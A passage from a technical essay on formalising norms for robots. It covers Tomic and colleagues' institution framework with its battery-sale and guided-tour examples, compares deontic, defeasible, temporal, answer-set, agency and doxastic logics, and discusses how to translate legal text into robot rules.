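In words, every agent in the role can perform at least one suitable behaviour with at least one suitable object. If the target is another role instead of an artifact, o stands for an agent in that role.

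A grounding is admissible if and only if every obligation norm is executable and every role has an allowed number of agents:

min(role) ≤ |A(role)| ≤ max(role).

Software can check this before anybody moves. Adherence, by contrast, concerns what happens over time. Tomic and colleagues define the meaning of a norm n as the set of all trajectories that comply with it, written ⟦n⟧. A trajectory τ adheres to an institution, given an admissible grounding, if

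τ ∈ ⟦n⟧ for every n ∈ Norms.

The trajectory has to comply with every norm. The designer must therefore say exactly which trajectories comply with each one. For the basic obligation, the definition is

⟦must(role, act, art)⟧ = {τ : ∀a ∈ A(role) ∃b ∈ B(act) ∃t such that b is active for a at time t}.

Every agent in the role has to activate a suitable behaviour at least once. The artifact appears on the left but not on the right, so this norm doesn't restrict which object the agent handles. A separate *use* norm requires the agent to use a suitable object whenever the behaviour is active.

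### Buying a battery

The paper's main worked example is a sale. Its institution has two roles, Buyer and Seller, with exactly one agent in each. The actions are Pay, ReceiveGoods, ReceivePayment and GiveGoods, and the artifacts are PayForm and Goods. Each action has one *must* norm and one *use* norm, and a *before* norm requires the buyer to pay before receiving the goods.

The buyer is nao, a small humanoid robot, and the seller is a person called Sally. The grounding links Pay and GiveGoods to the behaviour *give*, and ReceiveGoods and ReceivePayment to *take*. PayForm is cash and Goods is a battery. The same behaviour, *give*, can therefore be a payment or a delivery, depending on who performs it. With this grounding, each obligation needs one particular affordance:

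| Obligation | Affordance it needs |
|---|---|
| must(Buyer, Pay, PayForm) | (nao, give, cash) |
| must(Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods) | (nao, take, battery) |
| must(Seller, ReceivePayment, PayForm) | (Sally, take, cash) |
| must(Seller, GiveGoods, Goods) | (Sally, give, battery) |

The domain contains all four affordances, and each role has one agent, so the grounding is admissible.

Tomic and colleagues then compare two trajectories of four moments each. In both, nothing happens at moment 1, nao gives cash at moments 2 and 3, and Sally takes it at moment 3. In one trajectory, Sally gives nao the battery at moment 4. This trajectory adheres to the institution because all four obligations hold, both parties use the right objects, and nao finishes paying before it takes the battery.

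In the other trajectory, Sally hands the cash back at moment 4. All four obligations still hold, since Sally has given something and nao has taken something. The trajectory fails because use(Seller, GiveGoods, Goods) requires Sally to give a battery. The buyer's matching *use* norm fails too, because nao takes cash instead of goods.

The same norm would also rule out some ordinary sales. If nao pays with a large note, Sally has to give it change. But the grounding links GiveGoods to everything Sally gives, so under the general definition of *use* the change counts as the wrong goods. A designer could fix this by splitting *give* into one behaviour for money and another for merchandise. The legal distinction between change and goods affects how finely the designer has to describe the robot's behaviours.

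If the batteries are in a cabinet that Sally can't open, F no longer contains (Sally, give, battery), and the obligation must(Seller, GiveGoods, Goods) is no longer executable. Sally can still give cash, a credit card or a motor, but the grounding links Goods only to the battery. The other three obligations need different affordances and remain executable, but one failure makes the grounding inadmissible, so the software can call off the sale before nao pays.

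A new grounding could make the sale possible without changing the norms. If nao and Sally swap roles, nao can give the battery, and Sally can still give cash and take a battery. The example's third agent, a wheeled robot called turtlebot, can't replace Sally because the domain lists no affordances for it.

The designer could instead link Goods to both the motor and the battery. Sally can give a motor, and the test requires only one suitable object, so the grounding becomes admissible again. But the norms now allow Sally to deliver a motor even if the buyer came for a battery.

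### Checking a trajectory as a constraint satisfaction problem

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values each variable may take, and constraints on which values can occur together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. Sudoku is a familiar example. Tomic and colleagues turn the checking of a trajectory into such a problem in three steps:

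1. Create one variable for each state variable in the domain. Its value is the whole history of that state variable, such as when nao was giving something and when it wasn't.
2. Turn each norm into a constraint on these histories.
3. Add further constraints that fix every history to what happened in the trajectory under examination.

The problem has a solution if and only if the trajectory adheres to the institution. For example, if Sally returns the cash, the third step fixes cash as the object she gives at moment 4, but the *use* norm requires that object to be the battery. No assignment can satisfy both constraints, so the problem has no solution.

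In this form the method is impractical because there are too many possible histories. A single true-or-false variable over 100 moments has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Tomic and colleagues therefore assume that each state variable's history can be divided into stretches of time during which its value is constant. In the successful sale, nao's *give* is off at moment 1, on from 2 to 3, and off again at 4. To check the *before* norm, the program only has to compare the end of the payment, at moment 3, with the start of the *take*, at moment 4. The payment ends first, so the norm holds. Many planning and scheduling programs make the same assumption.

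The same constraints can also help a robot plan. If the third step is left out, the histories are not fixed, and a planner can search for values that satisfy all the norms. Tomic and colleagues list several other problems, which differ in what the program is given and what it has to find. In recognition, for instance, the program is given the trajectory but not the grounding, and has to work out who holds which role. The delivery robot would face this problem if it had to infer from behaviour which person near the gate was the guard.

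### Demonstrations with robots and people

Tomic and colleagues demonstrated the framework in their laboratory with a children's game. Letters are marked on the floor, and a runner has to visit each one and say a word beginning with that letter before moving on. A catcher chases the runner and wins by reaching the runner first. The norms oblige the runner to go to letters and say words, and the catcher to catch the runner.

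The runner was a Turtlebot, which could drive to any of the four letters. The catcher, a robot called mbot11, could only follow radio tags in the floor towards a tag reader, which the experimenters could mount under a robot or put in a person's shoe. A planner produced a plan that adhered to the norms, and the robots carried it out. The experimenters then made a child the runner by changing only the role grounding, and the norms stayed the same.

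The demonstration shows that software built on the framework can control real robots and that a person can take over a robot's role. Tomic and colleagues don't report the number of runs or a success rate, and they don't compare their method with another, so the demonstration provides little evidence of reliability.

The game also shows how easily a formal norm can differ from its intended meaning. Tomic and colleagues say that the runner has to say a word at every letter, but their definition of *must* is satisfied after one word. The catcher's obligation is even weaker. Because the grounding links Catch to following the runner, the catcher fulfils its duty as soon as it starts the chase. Read strictly, the grounding is also inadmissible, because the printed list of affordances omits (mbot11, followGradient, turtlebot1). The robot could follow the Turtlebot, so the error is in the list.

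*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) suggests remedying premature fulfilment by testing whether a behaviour succeeded, not merely whether it was active. In a sale, this would distinguish paying from holding out a banknote and dropping it.

Other studies used the framework to guide visitors through a building. Tomic, Wasik and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Institutions for Mixed Human-Robot Societies*, ran the guidance norms in a simulator with two groundings, which assigned different robots and objects to the same roles and artifacts. Wasik, Tomic and colleagues, in *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies*, then tried a version with real robots and visitors. A leader robot guided people down a corridor while a follower robot accompanied them. In the room at the end, a third robot described objects, and the leader drove up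 to the objects to point them out.

The follower had to keep a "comfortable distance" from the visitors. This is too vague for a motor controller, so Wasik and colleagues defined it as at least 1.6 m from an adult and 2.2 m from a child. In Grossi and Dignum's terms, being at least 1.6 m away counts as keeping a comfortable distance in the context of guiding adults. The follower also had to keep a formation in which the visitors stayed behind the leader, to within 0.65 m, the width of the robot.

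In 20 runs with two visitors each, the follower kept the formation for only about five seconds on average. Its error then grew and settled at around 1.5 m. Judging from the logs, a safety limit of 1 m/s seems to have prevented it from keeping up. The follower did keep the required distance from the visitors on average, but it may still have come too close at times, and Wasik and colleagues define compliance as requiring active norms to hold at every moment.

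In a questionnaire afterwards, the 40 visitors rated the follower the least understandable and least natural of the three robots, and they didn't notice that it was following social norms. All the runs used the norms, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred a follower without them. Wasik and colleagues conclude that designers should check norms against users' expectations in each application.

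Ten further runs tested how the robots reacted when a visitor fell behind. Each run had one visitor, whom the experimenters had asked to stop walking for about five seconds. Once the visitor was more than 3.2 m behind, the leader halted and the follower moved closer to encourage the visitor to return. The robots resumed the tour when the visitor caught up. In this version of the framework, norms can have conditions that switch them on and off, unlike the norms in the sale.

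### Where the framework falls short

An admissible grounding doesn't guarantee that a lawful plan exists. Tomic and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a deadline that rules out trajectories that would otherwise comply. Suppose we also add a consumer rule to the sale that requires the buyer to receive the goods before paying, so that the buyer can inspect them. The existing norm requires payment first. Every obligation is still executable, because nao and Sally can do everything they could do before. But paying would have to come both before and after receiving the goods, so no trajectory can satisfy all the norms.

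Physical limits can have the same effect. The admissibility test checks each obligation separately and ignores preconditions. It therefore passes a robot that has enough charge to pay or to collect the battery but not both, and a seller who can normally hand over batteries but has sold out. A planner with a full model of preconditions and effects still has to search for a plan.

The 2018 framework also gives each agent only one role, because it defines the role grounding as a function from agents to roles. This doesn't suit the delivery robot, which is a courier under its contract and a visitor under the site's rules. Both the guided-tour version and the 2019 version replace the function with a relation, so an agent can have several roles and can therefore acquire conflicting duties.

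Institutions can overlap. Tomic and colleagues mention that children playing a game at school must also obey the school's norms, but they leave the connection between institutions to later work. Their framework also takes the grounding as given, without representing who has the power to assign a role, and assumes that the state variables contain no perception errors.

The grounding does not allow exceptions to a counts-as rule. Once the designer links Pay to *give*, every *give* by the buyer counts as a payment, including one made at knifepoint. Grossi and Dignum's defeasible rules could cancel that conclusion, just as a threat cancels the effect of signing form 32. In Tomic and colleagues' framework, the designer would have to add a state variable for the threat and write the exception into the definition of each affected norm.

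Adherence is also all or nothing. Suppose Sally takes the cash, discovers that the last battery is broken, and immediately returns the money. Most people would think she had behaved properly, but the trajectory fails. It would also fail if she kept the money and gave nothing, so the definition doesn't distinguish an honest refund from a theft.

The 2019 version gives more detail about individual norms. A norm can be fulfilled, violated or neutral, so a customer who is still walking to the till hasn't yet broken the duty to pay. Software can report which norm was broken and when. But as before, a trajectory adheres only if it fulfils every norm.

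Adding the refund as another obligation, must(Seller, Refund, PayForm), would oblige Sally to refund every buyer, including those who had received their batteries. A condition would solve this problem, and Wasik and colleagues' version allows conditions. But the failure to deliver would remain a breach, so the trajectory still couldn't adhere.

Tomic and colleagues also let designers define new qualifiers, and one could require the seller either to deliver or to refund. The honest seller would then comply, but so would a seller who took money for batteries she never intended to supply, as long as she paid it back, because the norm would treat delivery and refund as equally good. In a real sale, the seller's primary duty is to deliver and the refund is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so the norms need to record the breach and the repair together.

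## Choosing a logic for the norms

Only some logics can record a breach and its repair together, as the battery sale requires. Formal languages also differ in how they handle exceptions, permissions, deadlines and uncertainty, so an engineer should work out what the language must express about the robot's norms before choosing one.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds the operator O, "it is obligatory that", to ordinary propositional logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three principles for the operator:

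- **K:** O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it is obligatory that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- **D:** O p → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** If p is provable, then O p is provable.

The operator gets its meaning from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For any given world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world holds in them. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and P p is true if p holds in at least one. Before the guard admits the delivery robot, the robot is outside the gate in every acceptable world, so staying outside is obligatory. It waits in some of those worlds and turns back in others, so it may do either.

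The logic also assumes that at least one world is always acceptable. Principle D follows, because if O p and O¬p were both true, p would be both true and false in that world. If the courier must bring a parcel through a gate that the site forbids it to pass, its obligations therefore produce a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.

Existing software can run this logic. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) translates it into a form that a general theorem prover called Hyper accepts, and applies it to a psychologists' card puzzle. But Broersen and colleagues call the name "standard" a misnomer, because the field no longer treats the system as a standard. Two old puzzles help explain why.

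### Ross's paradox

Three steps show that whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory:

1. Suppose that p → q is provable.
2. By necessitation, O(p → q) is provable.
3. By K, O p → O q is provable.

Because "the robot delivers the parcel" entails "the robot delivers the parcel or crushes it", a robot that must deliver the parcel must also deliver it or crush it. In Alf Ross's original example, from the 1940s, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it.

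On the possible-worlds reading, the derived obligation to deliver or crush the parcel is harmless. If the robot delivers the parcel in every acceptable world, then it also delivers or crushes it in every acceptable world, and crushing it still breaks the duty to deliver. Problems arise if software treats each derived obligation as a separate task, because a robot that crushes the parcel has then completed one of its tasks.

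Penalties raise a similar difficulty. In *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*, Robaldo and Liga consider John, who must pay £100 in cash. Standard deontic logic derives a second duty from this, to pay £100. If the law sets a penalty for breaking the first duty, it is unclear what penalty goes with the second. Robaldo and Liga propose using entailments to check whether someone has met a duty, without adding to the list of duties. If John must buy a vehicle and bicycles count as vehicles, he can comply by buying a bicycle. The proposal is sensible even without their starting assumption that an obligation without a penalty is ineffective. That assumption is doubtful, since a duty can guide a robot even if breaching it carries no penalty.

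### Chisholm's puzzle in a forbidden zone

Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle in 1963 about contrary-to-duty obligations. In a version for robots, let i mean "the robot is inside the forbidden zone" and w mean "the robot waits where it is". The site's rules and the facts are:

1. The robot ought to be outside the zone: O¬i.
2. It ought to be that if the robot is outside, it waits where it is: O(¬i → w).
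3. If the robot is inside, it ought to leave, and so ought not to wait where it is: i → O¬w.
4. The robot is inside: i.

These statements are consistent in ordinary English, and none of them follows from the others. In standard deontic logic, however, (1) and (2) give O w by principle K, while (3) and (4) give O¬w. The robot must both wait and not wait, which contradicts D.

Rewriting the conditionals does not help, because either change makes one of the site's rules redundant. If we write (3) as O(i → ¬w), like (2), it follows from (1) alone. So does O(i → w), which would require a robot in the zone to stay there. If we write (2) as ¬i → O w instead, it follows from (4), because a conditional with a false condition is automatically true.

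Many later logics have a separate notation for conditional duties, O(q|p), meaning "if p, then q is obligatory". The notation does not settle when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. Factual detachment derives O q from O(q|p) and the fact p, while deontic detachment derives it from O(q|p) and the obligation O p. If the rules about waiting and leaving are both conditional duties, factual detachment gives the robot inside the zone a duty to leave, and deontic detachment gives it a duty to wait. Using both without restriction recreates the contradiction.

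A robot that has to act now needs factual detachment, but the engineer must be careful about what counts as a fact. Suppose the rules forbid a robot to enter a zone, but also say that if it does enter, it must enter slowly. If the planner treats the robot's planned entry as a fact, it can derive a duty to enter slowly, so a plan to break the first rule produces an instruction for how to break it. It is safer to derive duties only from things that have happened or that the robot can no longer prevent.

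The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by whether they change the deontic operator, the conditional, the treatment of actions and agents, or the treatment of time. Changing the treatment of time works well for the forbidden zone, because the robot has a duty to wait before it enters and a duty to leave afterwards. It doesn't help with an example that Shea-Blymyer discusses, in which a holiday cottage must have no fence but any fence it has must be white, because both duties apply at the same moment. A hospital rule that no robot may be in a quiet ward, and that any robot there must mute its alarm, has the same form.

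### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) is built from conditional rules and lets one rule defeat another. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) presents a version with a set of facts, a set of rules, and a superiority relation that determines which rule prevails when two conflict. The paper contains definitions, proofs and legal examples, but no experiment.

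The wider family of defeasible logics has three types of rule:

- A **strict rule** has no exceptions. For example, every six-wheeled delivery robot is a vehicle. Governatori and colleagues leave strict rules out of their version for simplicity.
- A **defeasible rule** allows exceptions, like the rule that signing form 32 counts as consent. An arrow marked O introduces an obligation, as in Order ⇒O Pay: whoever places an order must pay. An arrow marked P introduces a permission.
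- A **defeater** can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. A defeater for special orders by premium customers can cancel the duty to pay within seven days without imposing any other duty.

A rule is applicable when the facts include its ordinary conditions and the program has already proved any obligations or permissions among its conditions. To prove that q is obligatory, the program needs an applicable obligation rule for q. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also be either inapplicable or weaker than some applicable rule for q. That stronger rule need not be the one that the proof started from, but it must be an obligation rule if the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater.

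To prove a permission, the program must find an applicable permission rule and deal in the same way with every obligation rule that requires the opposite. Two permission rules never conflict, so a robot can be permitted both to enter and to stay out.

#### Strong and weak permission

An act is strongly permitted if a norm expressly permits it, and weakly permitted if the program cannot prove that it is forbidden. Legal exceptions are often strong permissions, and an engineer who writes them as obligations changes their meaning. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. If the exception is written as an obligation that overrides the ban, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn.

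Acting on weak permission can be dangerous for a robot. In another of their examples, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If nobody has ranked the two rules, the program proves neither duty, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. A robot that treated weak permission as clearance could drive in just because its rules were incomplete. It should ask for help when two applicable rules conflict and neither outranks the other.

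#### The compensation operator

The operator ⊗ puts a duty and its repair in one rule. In x ⇒O a ⊗ b, condition x makes a obligatory, and if a is not fulfilled, b becomes obligatory. Governatori and colleagues apply it to an invoice:

Invoice ⇒O PayBy7days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest

A customer who misses the deadline and the first interest payment but pays the 10% has complied with this rule, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time. If an engineer writes three separate rules instead, the same customer has broken two of them.

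This fits the refund in the battery sale but is less convincing for punishments. Governatori and colleagues encode an Australian ban on unlicensed credit activity as ¬CreditActivity ⊗ 2000CivilPenaltyUnits, so an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty counts as complying with the rule. Parliament presumably didn't intend the penalty to be a fee for permission to lend. A designer should use ⊗ only for remedies that the law accepts as putting matters right, and write other penalties as separate rules.

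A second operator, ⊙, ranks permissions by preference. The program moves to the next permission only when it has refuted the previous one. This suits a robot that may use the ramp, or the lift if some rule forbids the ramp. It fits the paper's own example less well, because American copyright law lets an owner choose statutory damages instead of actual damages, but under the definitions the owner has no strong permission to claim statutory damages while actual damages are available.

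### Working through a rule set by hand

The rules for the staff-only gate need only two lines and a ranking:

- r₁: Vehicle ⇒O ¬Inside ⊗ Leave
- r₂: Admitted ⇒P Inside
- r₂ > r₁

Rule r₁ requires a vehicle to be outside, and to leave if it is inside. Rule r₂ permits an admitted robot to be inside, and it takes priority over r₁.

Before the robot is admitted, the facts are Vehicle and ¬Inside. Rule r₁ is applicable, but r₂ is not, because Admitted is not among the facts. No applicable rule conflicts with r₁, so the robot has a duty to be outside. It is already outside, so the duty to leave does not arise.

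**With the exception.** When the guard waves, the facts become Vehicle, Admitted and ¬Inside, and both rules are applicable. The program cannot prove that the robot must be outside, because no obligation rule is stronger than r₂, but it can prove that the robot may be inside, because r₂ defeats r₁. The robot therefore has a strong permission to enter but no duty to do so. Without the ranking, r₂ would still block the duty to be outside but could not establish the permission, so the robot would have only a weak permission.

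**After a breach.** A trolley pushes an unadmitted robot through the gate, so the facts are Vehicle and Inside. Rule r₁ again gives a duty to be outside. The robot has broken that duty, so the program moves to the next duty in the rule, which is to leave. The duty to be outside does not contradict the fact Inside, because it does not imply that the robot is outside. Chisholm's rule about waiting, written as ¬Inside ⇒O Wait, does not apply because ¬Inside is no longer a fact, so the robot has no conflicting duty to wait.

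Governatori and colleagues' definition could cause trouble in a real robot because it treats a duty as broken unless the facts list it as fulfilled. Suppose the robot has not yet been admitted, and a sensor fails to report whether it is outside, so the facts contain only Vehicle. The program would treat the duty to stay outside as broken and order the robot to leave, even though it had never entered. To prevent this, either the perception software has to supply an explicit ¬Inside or the engineer has to change the definition.

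The other problem appears when the robot obeys and drives out. If the software updates the facts to Vehicle and ¬Inside, they match the facts before admission and no longer show that a breach occurred. The logic evaluates a single set of facts and cannot refer to earlier or later ones, so the engineer must either keep a log or use a language that represents time.

### What temporal logic adds and what it lacks

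A temporal logic evaluates a formula over a whole run of a system. With the operators ALWAYS, EVENTUALLY and UNTIL, an engineer can state order and deadlines:

- **Order:** ¬Inside UNTIL Admitted. The robot is outside until someone admits it.
- **Deadline:** ALWAYS ((Inside ∧ ¬Admitted) → EVENTUALLY within 30 s ¬Inside). Whenever the robot is inside without admission, it is outside again within 30 seconds.

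In the usual definition, UNTIL also requires the awaited event to happen. A robot that waited outside all day and was never admitted would not satisfy the formula for order. The formula therefore needs the weaker version of the operator, which allows the wait to continue indefinitely.

Some temporal logics for measured quantities also give degrees of satisfaction. For example, if a norm requires the tour robot to always stay at least 1.6 m from an adult, the degree can be the smallest value of (distance − 1.6 m) during the run. If the robot's closest approach is 1.5 m, the degree is −0.1 m, and if it is 0.4 m, the degree is −1.2 m. Both runs break the norm, but a planner can use the degree to choose the smaller breach. The degree doesn't measure legal seriousness, though. A robot that is 0.1 m too close for an hour gets the same degree as one that is 0.1 m too close for an instant, and someone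 has to decide how to trade centimetres of distance against seconds of delay.

Plain temporal logic has no operator for permission. If the delivery robot waits outside for a minute, its movements are the same whether or not it had permission to enter, so no formula about those movements can distinguish the two cases. The engineer would have to record the permission as a separate fact.

In temporal logic, the engineer has to edit the formula to add each exception. For example, ALWAYS (Inside → Admitted) becomes ALWAYS (Inside → (Admitted ∨ Emergency)). In DDL, the engineer can instead add a new rule and rank it. Joining temporal formulas with "and" also gives them equal priority, so a conflict between a traffic sign and a police officer's instruction makes the whole specification impossible to satisfy.

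An obligation can also involve two different times, which Broersen and colleagues call its validity time, when the obligation is in force, and its reference time, when the required action must happen. Suppose a guard tells the robot at noon to be off the site by six, then withdraws the order at three. The obligation is in force from noon to three, but its reference time is six. A formula that says only "outside by six" doesn't represent the withdrawal. Researchers have combined temporal and deontic operators since at least 1981 to handle such cases.

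### Running rules with answer set programming

Answer set programming is a way to execute rules. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a program called a solver finds the sets of conclusions that are consistent with them, which are called answer sets. The gate needs three rules, in which ":-" means "if":

- `forbidden :- vehicle, not admitted.`
- `{enter}.`
- `violation :- enter, forbidden.`

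The middle line lets the solver include *enter* or leave it out. Given the fact *vehicle*, the solver derives *forbidden* and finds two answer sets, one in which the robot stays out and one in which it enters and commits a violation. An instruction to minimise violations makes the solver choose the first. If the programmer adds the fact *admitted*, the solver no longer derives *forbidden*, and neither answer set contains a violation.

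The word "not" here means that the program cannot derive the statement, so missing information counts as false. This makes the first rule cautious, since the robot stays outside if a radio message is lost. A rule such as `permitted :- not forbidden` would be dangerous, because if the perception software failed to classify the robot as a vehicle, the program would have no ban to apply and would permit entry.

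Conflicting rules can also produce several answer sets. In the park example, a programmer might write that entry is forbidden unless it is required, and required in an emergency unless it is forbidden. The solver returns one answer set with the ban and another with the duty, whereas DDL would establish neither. The programmer must then decide whether the robot may act on any one answer set or only on conclusions that all of them share.

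Words like *forbidden* and *violation* have no built-in meaning in such a program. The programmer defines them through the rules, which makes the method flexible but also makes the words easy to define wrongly. Furbach and Schon criticise logic programs of this general kind because building their models requires more complex reasoning, which they doubt people can easily follow. They were writing about modelling human thought, but the difficulty also matters to a lawyer who has to check a robot's rules.

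### Horty's logic of agency

The philosopher John Horty developed a logic that evaluates the choices open to an agent. It builds on the operator for "agent i sees to it that φ". The logic models time as a tree in which each branch is a possible history, and every history has a numerical value. Each choice open to an agent at a given moment leaves only some histories possible. An agent sees to it that φ when φ holds in every history that its choice leaves open.

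One choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that φ if every optimal choice guarantees φ.

In an invented example, a robot reaches a crossing as a cyclist approaches. The values are:

| Robot's choice | Cyclist rides on | Cyclist stops |
|---|---|---|
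| Wait | 8 | 7 |
| Cross | 0 | 10 |
| Turn back | 6 | 6 |

Waiting is better than turning back in both columns, so turning back is not optimal. Waiting is better than crossing if the cyclist rides on, and crossing is better if the cyclist stops, so neither dominates the other and both are optimal. The robot therefore ought not to turn back, but it has no obligation to wait, even though crossing could cause a collision. The logic doesn't account for how likely or severe a collision would be.

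A conditional obligation depends only on the histories in which its condition holds. Given that the cyclist rides on, waiting is the only optimal choice, so the robot ought to wait. The same method applies to the cottage fence, where Shea-Blymyer assigns the value 9 to no fence, 8 to a white fence and 7 to any other fence. The owner therefore ought to have no fence, but given that there is one, it ought to be white.

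The solution fails when the breach is already settled. If a fence stands in every remaining history, every optimal choice guarantees a fence, and the logic implies that the owner ought to have one. Similarly, if a robot will be inside the forbidden zone for the next second whatever it does, the logic implies that it ought to be inside for that second. A designer can avoid this by stating the duty in terms of what the robot can still change, such as whether it is outside within 30 seconds.

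The logic is attractive for autonomous systems because it separates what the robot guarantees from what depends on other people. Shea-Blymyer's survey reports an algorithm that checks deontic formulas against a model of a system, so an engineer could test before deployment whether a robot's choices meet an obligation. But the logic needs a value for every possible future, and a traffic code does not supply these numbers. In the crossing example, changing one cell from 7 to 11 is enough to create a duty to wait.

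### Norms that depend on what the robot believes

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) addresses uncertainty more directly. "Doxastic" means concerning belief. In this logic, Bc means that the agent believes c, and B̂c means that it considers c possible, that is, it does not believe that c is false.

Their example is an autonomous car with an emergency vehicle behind it. Let r mean that the car moves to the right and c that a cyclist is there. The norm F(r|Bc) forbids moving right if the car believes there is a cyclist. The stricter norm F(r|B̂c) forbids it if the car cannot rule out a cyclist. If the car's view is blocked and it has no belief either way, it may move right under the first norm but not the second.

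The logic allows obligations only for simple statements and for other norms, so it cannot express "post the letter or burn it" as a duty, and Ross's paradox does not arise. It uses factual detachment and allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

When the robot can't satisfy every norm, it chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. Engesser and Ciabattoni give weight 1 to the norm of moving right for the emergency vehicle and weight 2 to the norm of not moving right when a cyclist is present. A car that does not know whether a cyclist is present assumes the worst case for each decision. Moving right could incur a violation of weight 2, while staying put incurs one of weight 1, so the car stays put. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm, so the best decision given the car's beliefs differs from the best decision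 given the facts.

Engesser and Ciabattoni remove the difference by writing the norms in terms of belief. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. Staying put now has a cost of 0 from both points of view. They prove that the two kinds of optimum always coincide when the norms are written this way, the agent's beliefs are true, and every available decision is consistent with the facts and norms. For such problems, standard optimisation software can find the best decision.

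The cost is zero only because the norm has changed, and the ambulance is still stuck behind the car. The condition on beliefs also requires them to be true but not complete. A car with its rear camera switched off may have no belief about an emergency vehicle, and therefore no duty to make way. The language cannot express a duty to hold a belief, so a designer who writes norms like these should add a separate duty to keep the sensors working and use them.

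Engesser and Ciabattoni report proofs and small worked examples. They plan to implement and test the method, and to extend agents' possible beliefs to include constitutive norms.

### Matching the language to the need

The table compares the basic versions described above. "Encoded" means a programmer can write the feature into the rules, but the language gives it no fixed meaning.

| Need | Standard deontic | Defeasible deontic | Temporal | Answer set | Horty's | Doxastic |
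|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties after a breach | No | Yes | Yes | Encoded | Unless settled | Yes |
| Exceptions and priority | No | Yes | No | Encoded | No | By weights |
| Express permission | No | Yes | No | Encoded | No | No |
| Deadlines | No | No | Yes | Encoded | No | No |
| Measured shortfall | No | No | In some versions | Encoded | No | No |
| Choices of other agents | No | No | No | Encoded | Yes | No |
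| Belief-dependent norms | No | No | No | Encoded | No | Yes |

No language in the table meets every need. There are good reasons to use the simplest one that can express the norms in question, rather than combine several, and one of them is computing time. Governatori and colleagues prove that computing time in their system grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. Checking consistency in Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic is NP-complete even without beliefs, so no known method is fast in every case, and they conjecture that beliefs make it harder. This may not matter for a robot with twenty rules.

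It matters more that people can check the result. A lawyer could follow the evaluation of r₁ and r₂ on paper and object to the ranking, but few lawyers could say whether a history should score 7 or 11.

A simpler logic can also meet many of these needs. For example, a car that must not move right when it can't rule out a cyclist doesn't need a logic of belief, because its perception software can supply the fact CyclistNotRuledOut for an ordinary rule to use. Belief operators become useful when the car has to reason about what other drivers believe, or about its own uncertainty over which norms exist. Researchers have used classical logic for care-robot rules and temporal formulas for traffic law, though each lacks features that other robots need.

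Rules can also be too simple. An engineer could reduce the gate to a single fact, MayEnter, and a single rule, and leave another program to work out who waved, whether that person was on duty and whether the order still stood. The rule would be easy to read, but the legal reasoning would be in code that no lawyer sees. A language is adequate only if the distinctions the law makes appear in the rules themselves. For the delivery robot, an engineer can use DDL to represent the ban, the admission and the duty to leave, and one temporal formula to check that the robot leaves within 30 seconds.

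## Turning legal text into rules a robot can apply

The two rules for the staff-only gate were easy to write because nobody had to find them in a legal text. A real courier firm would give its engineer the site's regulations, a delivery contract and a traffic code, all written for people. There are two main ways to turn such texts into code. In the first, lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers work together to write rules for a particular robot. In the second, someone translates a statute, by hand or with a language model.

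### Isomorphism and open texture

In legal knowledge representation, isomorphism is a close match between a provision's text and its encoding. Each provision has its own rule or group of rules, and an exception in the text is a separate exception in the code, so a lawyer can check the encoding against the original sentence by sentence. The encoding of the gate is isomorphic if the site's regulations state the ban in one sentence and the exception for admitted vehicles in another. An engineer could merge the two into one rule that bans vehicles without admission. The merged rule is shorter, but if the operator repeals the exception, someone has to find every rule that contains a piece of it.

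A close match doesn't help when the text itself is unclear. A legal term has open texture if there are cases where it's unsettled whether the term applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the idea familiar with the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. A lorry is clearly a vehicle, but a toy car or a knee-high delivery robot may not be. Drafters often leave terms open on purpose. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives "reasonable distance", "safe manner" and "due care" as examples of terms that let the law fit many situations.

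A court can wait for a borderline case before deciding what a vague term covers, but a robot may need an answer within a second. The engineer therefore has to either add a decision that the legal text doesn't contain, or leave the term undefined in the code and have a person or another program apply it.

### Eliciting rules for a care robot

Townsend, Paterson and Arvind (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, propose a method for the first route. It produces SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The method has four steps:

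1. Identify the high-level principles that apply, such as respect for privacy.
2. Identify what the robot can do.
3. Write a preliminary rule.
4. Look for conflicts between the rule and the robot's capabilities. If there are any, resolve them, refine the rule and repeat this step.

Philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and experts in the field of use help turn legal text into rules. In a care home, it would be good to include residents too, because the rules govern what the robot does in their bedrooms.

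The method's main example is a care robot that opens curtains. The finished rule requires the robot to open them when the user tells it to. If the user is undressed, the robot instead leaves them closed and explains why, but it still opens them if the user is highly distressed.

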